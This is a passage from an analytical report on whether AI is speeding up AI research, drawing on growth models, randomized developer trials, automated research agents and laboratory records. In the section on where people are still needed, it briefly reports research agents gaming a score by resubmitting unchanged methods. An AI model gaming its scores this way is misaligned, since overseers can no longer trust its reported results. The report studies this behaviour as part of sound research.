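| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
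| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

The result depends on which of the two published growth rates is used. With Ho's, the reported 9 percent is above the threshold, and the same survey answers would imply that the acceleration has already begun.

The last row is open to some doubt. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the formula's figure of 6.5 implies that better software alone would raise the index by 15 points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, so extra training compute would have contributed little. That may be right for this period, given Ho's observation that training compute hardly grew. But the tenfold rate and the figure of 6.5 come from different studies, and nobody has shown that they can be combined.

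The 9 percent is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also covers only people's productivity, and research needs computers for experiments too. If staff make up a third of research and the elasticity is 1, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 percent. Over 16 points, this is about 3 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

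But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the effect of each point. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, each of those four would have raised productivity by about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging how strong the loop is now.

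### What laboratories would need to measure

The most important missing number is the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. They cite work from 2023 implying that a one-point rise in the index has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If AI labor makes up a tenth of research spending, a one-point rise increases total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent. To reach the 15 percent threshold, AI labor would have to make up at least half of research spending at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower one. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a quarter to a half would be enough.

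This share may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth also makes the usual estimate of *r* less reliable. If staff and computers for experiments both triple each year, total inputs triple however a laboratory divides its budget between them. But if a tenth of the budget goes to AI labor that grows 100-fold in a year, while the other inputs still triple, total inputs weighted by spending grow 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, the estimate of *r* is about 0.76 instead of 1. Neither figure would be trustworthy, though, because the method requires steady growth, which would have ended.

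A yearly record of compute used for experiments, excluding final training runs, would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's work. Staff numbers would be more useful if they separated researchers from sales and operations staff, since analysts now have to use total headcount. Records of spending on data would show how much of the measured progress laboratories have bought from outside suppliers.

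On the output side, the compute used to train models since 2024 is mostly secret, so efficiency growth is least certain for the years in which AI began to help with research. Testing the same algorithms at several scales would show how much of that growth would continue if the supply of new computers stopped. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the cost of running a finished system. That cost has fallen very fast, partly because of better chips, and nobody knows whether research reduces it as readily as it improves training efficiency.

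## What controlled experiments show about replacing human thinking

Company records mix the effect of AI help with other changes in the same years, such as larger staffs and more compute. A randomized trial can isolate the effect of AI help because it randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit behind the NanoGPT test described earlier, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

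The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because much of the evidence on AI's contribution to research is people's own estimates, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
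|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 20 percent of her time overall, but if she holds back those four tasks, the trial will show no saving.

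Some developers chose not to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favor AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20 percent. This adjustment can only extrapolate from the people who took part. The first trial was also missing some tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, so the first trial may have overstated the slowdown.

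METR could randomize AI access by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI could still refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more of them to accept random assignment.

In all these trials a person stays in charge of the work, so the results measure partial automation. An experimenter has to give machines a whole problem to find out how much of the thinking they can replace.

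### Agents that search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and claims that the model's source does not support. For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to make the fault rarer. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and could see the other agents' results.

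The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}},$$

and then took the geometric mean of the shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other scores 20 percent. A method that brings no improvement on one of them scores zero, however well it does on the other. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

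The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the gains did not come only from tuning to the tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

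The conditions favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per fault and learned from each result, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the method with the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods and people refining them.

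They also tested whether agents do better when a person sets the direction. In 30 runs the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose for themselves. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same published research and relied on it heavily, so this result does not show that they can do without human ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one approach that builds on earlier published work.

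An AI judge rated the human ideas about as original as the agents' winning methods. On a 100-point scale, it gave the agents' method for sycophancy 39 and the human ideas 36. For power seeking, another of the faults, the ratings were 42 and 41. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the agents' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In a separate safety audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

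One of their experiments comes closer to the self-improving loop. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. This shows that a weaker system can do useful work on a stronger one. But it is only part of a loop, because the agent had been working to raise its score on that same audit, and better behavior does not make a model a better researcher.

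### Why machine gains may level off

NanoGPT is a harder test because programmers had already cut its training time from 45 minutes to less than two before the agents started. To compare the agents with those programmers, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

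METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on improvements that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates of the work behind other records, and estimated that each 1 percent reduction took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. It then had agents try to improve on a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

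Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Cost of a 1% improvement by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
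| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The gains of about 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for GPT-5.5 do not depend on that price. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of the first gain and 50 percent of the second. At $2,500 for each 1 percent, people could have made the acceptable changes for about $2,250 and $1,250.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because 70 to 90 percent of their spending went to experiments, while the cost given for humans excludes compute. METR expects a more economical setup would lower the agents' cost but probably not increase the largest improvement they could reach.

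Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why such gains level off. They compare improvements to apples on a tree and an AI agent to a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Let *p* be the share of the apples within its reach. If a laboratory spends *x*<sub>H</sub> on people and *x*<sub>M</sub> on machines, which find apples at rates *u* and *v*, then

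$$\text{share still unpicked}=p\,e^{-ux_H-vx_M}+(1-p)\,e^{-ux_H}.$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and machines can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose machines can reach 30 percent of the apples, people pick about a tenth of the remaining apples for every $1,000 spent on their work, and machines pick the apples they can reach ten times as fast for the same money.

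| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $3,000 | 26% | 29% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% |

The expenditure horizon in this example, the spending at which people and machines would have found the same share, is about $3,400, and that share is 29 percent. Another $3,400 would take people to 49 percent but machines only to 30 percent. So even when one agent run is worth as much as one person's work, two runs may be worth less than two people's work.

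In this model, a new AI system produces a one-time gain (a level effect). It quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and then progress depends on people again and is no faster than before. Jones's equation cannot represent this because it combines all ideas into a single stock, treating an easy improvement and a deep one as the same if they save the same amount of compute. Cunningham and Shetty give an example of each from the NanoGPT competition. The deep one is Muon, a training method that people invented for the competition, which cut training time by 21 percent and has since been used in far larger models. The easy one is an AI contribution that replaced slow pieces of code with faster library functions and saved about 1.2 percent.

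A feedback loop is still possible if each generation of AI can find enough of the harder improvements to improve its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. METR's results also don't prove that agents face a fixed ceiling. The newest models' gains kept rising slowly as spending reached thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled. Some of the easier improvements had also been made before the runs began, since METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April.

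Surprisingly, people needed about as many hours for each 1 percent improvement when training lasted one and a half minutes as when it lasted three. If so, *β*, the measure of how fast ideas become harder to find, was close to zero over that range, and *r* was very high. METR's estimates of hours are rough, and it doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Even an accurate *r* measured from human research may be too high for a loop that runs on machines, because the agents' returns fell off much faster on the same problem.

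### Choosing ideas before testing them

A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers has to choose which experiments to run. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. The model being tested must pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

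Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The test is short enough that this lead could be luck. If all 19 models in their main comparison guessed independently, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one scored 60 percent or higher. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing. All the other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard deviations of chance.

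The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Before the discussions, the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal, and their preferences matched in only 53 percent of cases. The 77 percent figure applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear and confident preference.

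Part of the models' weakness may be easy to correct. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs.

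Still, the result weakens one of the more optimistic theoretical arguments. Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length. But systems that can work on a program for hours are little better than chance at choosing between two proposals, which takes a researcher minutes.

### Where people are still needed

Chen and colleagues' agents did well without human direction, although models choose poorly between proposals. The two results are compatible if quick trials can make up for poor judgment. Suppose one idea in 50 works. An agent that tests each idea for half an hour finds it within 25 hours. If each test takes a month, trying all 50 in turn takes more than four years. Someone who can rule out most of the bad ideas in advance could then save years, and when ideas can't be tested, judgment is the only guide.

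This fits the idea that human work persists where results are hard to check, but that idea doesn't fully explain the NanoGPT results. Anyone can measure a change to NanoGPT within minutes, yet people still achieved more than agents at larger budgets because some improvements took a deeper idea than the agents found. The experiments also used different AI systems and compared them with people working under very different conditions, so this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. A fair test would give the same agents and people two versions of one problem, one with immediate scores and one without.

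Even measurable work leaves something for people to do. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. AI monitors checked for cheating, but people had defined it, chosen the ten faults and approved the benchmarks. A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so an agent working toward a score would have no reason to look for it.

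Results on short tasks with clear goals are therefore weak evidence about a whole research program, in which somebody has to find the problem and decide when to abandon a line of work. Small errors also accumulate. If a program has 20 steps, each step goes right 95 percent of the time, and nobody notices the mistakes, the program succeeds only 36 percent of the time. The newest systems still fall short in ordinary office work as well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

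The experiments are also small in scale. Chen and colleagues' agents evaluated each method after half an hour of training, but the researchers expect some serious faults to appear only when a system works for days. An improvement to a model as small as NanoGPT may also fail in one that takes months to train. Muon succeeded at both scales, but testing whether an agent's discoveries do too requires far more compute than finding them.

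### Experiments on the loop itself

Nobody has yet measured directly how much faster AI research goes when researchers multiply and compute does not. Ho and Whitfill propose to start by giving researchers different compute budgets at random and comparing how much they improve AI software. By the equal-weight formula used earlier for researchers and compute, a team whose budget falls to a tenth would keep the following share of its progress:

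| Elasticity between researchers and compute | Progress with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 43% |

These outcomes differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them, but it would need many teams because research is so uneven. Even a rough answer would be useful, since Whitfill and Wu's estimates from company data span this whole range. Ho and Whitfill also suggest experiments that control algorithms and training data separately to show how much each contributed to past progress. Only a few companies have enough compute to repeat any of these experiments at the scale of the largest models.

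It is easier to vary the number of researchers with AI agents than with people, and Trammell proposes a test with growing groups of agents. To tell whether a group is duplicating work or running out of improvements it can find, an experimenter could compare 100 agents working for a day with one agent working for 100 days, with the same starting point and total compute. If the single agent gets much further, the group is losing effort to duplication or to waiting for results. If both stall at the same level, the agents have probably reached the limit of what they can find.

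Trammell would also vary the tools that agents use to coordinate, to see whether better tools let larger groups work productively. Chen and colleagues found a first hint that they do. When the researchers removed the forum where five agents shared results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap, down from 23 percent. But they ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference.

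Repeating METR's test with each new AI system, always from the same NanoGPT record, would show how quickly agents are getting better at finding harder improvements. The test is valid only if the systems did not learn the later records in training, which becomes harder to ensure as the starting record ages. METR already found such contamination when it started agents from one of the early records.

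## What company records and surveys show

Only a few companies have thousands of researchers, huge amounts of compute and the newest AI systems at work on the same problem, so their records cover conditions that small experiments leave out. But the records mix the effect of AI with that of other changes, and each company decides what to count and publish.

### What the laboratories have recorded

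The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Chan and colleagues add a later Anthropic figure on how much work needs only high-level supervision. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement about its compute. The figures for Google DeepMind come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026.

| Company | What it counted | Result | Period |
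|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | From low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Approved lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times as many | 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs coding systems for its own staff | 100 times as large | Six months to July 2026 |
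| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to | About 88% | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Speed-up in its own AI progress | None of significance | October 2026 |

Anthropic's 80 percent is Claude's share of the lines that enter the company's production code. Its leaders put the share at 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code count too. The 80 percent figure is somewhat hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in lines per engineer. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and adds 800 now. If Claude writes 80 percent of them, 160 lines remain, which is more than she wrote without help. Engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's lines, and that the remainder includes code generated by other programs. It also says that the eightfold rise almost certainly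 overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality.

The 26 percent figure is closer to automation as defined in growth models, since it counts work that nobody directed step by step, but it depends on where Anthropic draws the line between high-level and ordinary supervision. It is also a poor basis for extrapolation. The share grew from 1 to 26 percent in five months, nearly doubling each month on average. At that pace it would have come close to 100 percent by October, but people still did essential parts of the work then.

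The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding systems rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have been at most 1 percent at the start. The increase is still informative, because a chip that runs a coding system is not available for an experiment, and OpenAI evidently thought the exchange worthwhile. But the figure measures what the company put into research and doesn't measure how much more research it produced.

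DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. About 12 percent of DeepMind's code changes needed no person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's figure was 26 percent, but the two companies counted different things.

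### Why much more code can mean little more progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Writing code takes three of them, and the rest goes to choosing the question, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If coding becomes free, the project takes seven weeks, so it runs 10/7, or 1.43, times as fast. If coding takes a share *c* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the general formula is

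$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project spent on coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

If AI wrote every line of code in the ten-week project, the project would still run less than one and a half times as fast. If people need an extra week to review the code, the speed-up falls to 1.25 times, and with three extra weeks it disappears. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. It now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

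Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to ask what an eightfold increase in code implies. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as design and testing. If coding then took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as much code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time. So either the other work limits output less than this assumes, or much of the new code is code that engineers would not have bothered to write before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

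Some of the work AI does is certainly new. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left the errors alone, so the fixes were worth something, but less than four years of an engineer's best work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the same point in October 2025. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The same thing may be happening outside the AI labs. In 2025, programmers saved about a billion changes to GitHub, the main site for storing code. By mid-2026, they and their AI systems were saving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

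Much of the time not spent coding goes to judgment. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real sessions when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. AI models proposed a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It rated the best model's idea better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it rated the models' ideas better only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures hold for the newest model, it would beat researchers overall only if they took a wrong turn more than two-thirds of the time.

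Anthropic doubts that judgment will hold research back for long. It argues that changes as deep as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues give a less encouraging account of the past decade, attributing most of the gain in training efficiency to just two changes.

Faster researchers also do not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in two steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computers for their experiments, and if labor and compute matter equally, progress in AI software rises only with the square root of the gain in labor. Better AI software, in turn, is only part of overall progress, because laboratories also train each new model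 with more compute. For the project in which coding became free, the steps work out as follows, if software accounts for half of overall progress:

$$1.43\ \rightarrow\ \sqrt{1.43}\approx1.20\ \rightarrow\ \frac{1+1.20}{2}=1.10.$$

A laboratory where AI writes all the code might therefore improve its models only 10 percent faster than before. That gain would be hard to see in a capability index, so DeepMind's two findings are compatible.

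Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). This could be consistent with the October report, because a laboratory needs more research effort to keep up its pace as ideas become harder to find, and AI may have supplied the additional effort. The pace may also have changed since October. But until DeepMind publishes newer figures, the index should count for more than a remark in an interview.

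### How fast Anthropic's models have improved

Anthropic let METR examine its records more closely than outsiders usually can. A METR team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal that a grader can check.

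The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The middle column of the table shows the results listed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The last column applies that guess to each result, which METR did not do.

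| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace with only AI's part of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The historical rate may also have been unusually slow.

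The lowest of these estimates would fit DeepMind's report of steady progress, but the main one would not. The two companies may differ in how much their AI systems help. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reasons for the 80 percent guess are also redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

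Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR found AI could not yet contribute both significantly and on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs this might change soon. METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding progress back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, partly because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

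Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's reading of the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that autumn that it might soon reach this threshold, but Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has.

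If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. When compute and software contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. By the square-root rule, researchers then have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten colleagues would achieve less because they would get in each other's way.

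Other estimates of how staff productivity affects overall progress are very different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Staff had reported a fourfold gain, so doubling progress would take a gain of about fortyfold.

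| Who made the estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so even if we accurately measured how much AI helps each researcher, its effect on AI progress would remain very uncertain. Measuring progress directly, as METR and DeepMind tried to do, is more useful.

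### Mathematics with little human work

In the records above, people and AI systems share the work. OpenAI's mathematics release comes closer to showing machines producing ideas alone. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven.

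A proof is a non-rival idea, like a recipe. For most of these problems, the only human work during the attempt was writing one prompt. The number of attempts depended on compute, so a company with twice as many computers could have tried twice as many problems with hardly any more staff. In the growth models, ideas must become independent of the number of people in this way before automation can end growth's dependence on population.

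People still did a lot of work before and after the attempts. Mathematicians had posed the problems, in some cases after years of working out what was worth asking. OpenAI's staff built the model and decided what to give it. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, estimated in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves about 400 manuscripts for people to check. If each took one day, a specialist would need almost two working years. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

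People also have to work out whose ideas a proof builds on. Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In November, five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on.

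Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because proofs are easy to check. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line without any laboratory, customer or training run. OpenAI lost little besides compute on the roughly 3,600 problems where the model made no progress. If a laboratory instead had 4,000 ideas for training a better AI system, and each took a day on 100 chips to test, the tests would occupy a cluster of 10,000 chips for 40 days. Some of the ideas that worked in those small trials would fail at full scale.

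The release is strong evidence that machines can find new ideas with very little human labor per idea. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because most theorems do not make the next AI system better at research.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys are the most common source of figures on how much AI helps. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. Cotra mentions more recent, informal estimates by Anthropic's staff.

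| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers | Value of their work in March 2025 | 1.3 times |
| Technical workers | Value of their work in March 2026 | 2 times |
| Technical workers | Value of their work in March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 times |
| Technical workers | Current speed | 3 times |
| Anthropic research staff | Output in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, informally | Gain from internal models, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

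Across METR's questions about value, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the threefold gain in speed. The gap makes sense if people do their most valuable tasks first. Suppose a programmer used to finish one task a day, worth $100. With AI she finishes three, but the second is worth $60 and the third $20. She works three times as fast and produces 1.8 times as much value. Anthropic tried to avoid counting such lower-value extra tasks by asking only about the kinds of projects its staff would have worked on anyway.

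Careful wording does not help if people misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first randomized trial did. METR's survey respondents estimated AI's benefit in March 2025 at 1.3 times. Around that time, the developers in the trial took longer with AI than without it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives reason to suspect that 1.3 is too high. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had its past findings in mind. If so, people lower their estimates once they know about the bias.

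People also tend to answer for themselves rather than for their organization. An engineer who finishes her code in half the time counts the hours she saves, but a colleague who has to review twice as much code may not attribute the extra work to AI. METR (2026) found other problems with a survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including a small sample, questions that were not detailed enough, and framing that could have influenced the answers. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold, but considers the general picture plausible.

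The trend in these answers is more believable than their level, because a constant bias cancels out when the same people answer the same question about different years. But METR's respondents had to recall the earlier year, and their expectation that AI must have improved may have biased their memories.

Executives report far smaller effects from AI in *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 of them by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and others. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If by productivity they meant output per worker, these figures imply about 0.6 percent fewer jobs.

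These answers can be right even if programmers have become much more productive. If programmers earn 5 percent of a firm's wages and become twice as productive, the firm could produce the same output with 2.5 percent less labor, which an executive could easily miss among changes in prices and demand. Employees may also keep some of the time they save, or spend it on work that doesn't increase sales. Most of the three years in question came before the AI systems that Anthropic's staff described. The survey does rule out a large effect on most firms by early 2026, which is consistent with national statistics that show no acceleration.

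### Forecasts

Forecasts combine evidence like this with judgment about how people and machines will behave in situations nobody has observed. In August 2025, METR published forecasts from a small panel, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. The panel estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave it 8 percent. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at one laboratory had roughly doubled. The two measures differ, but if METR's estimate is right, the panel's scenario looks considerably more likely than it did then.

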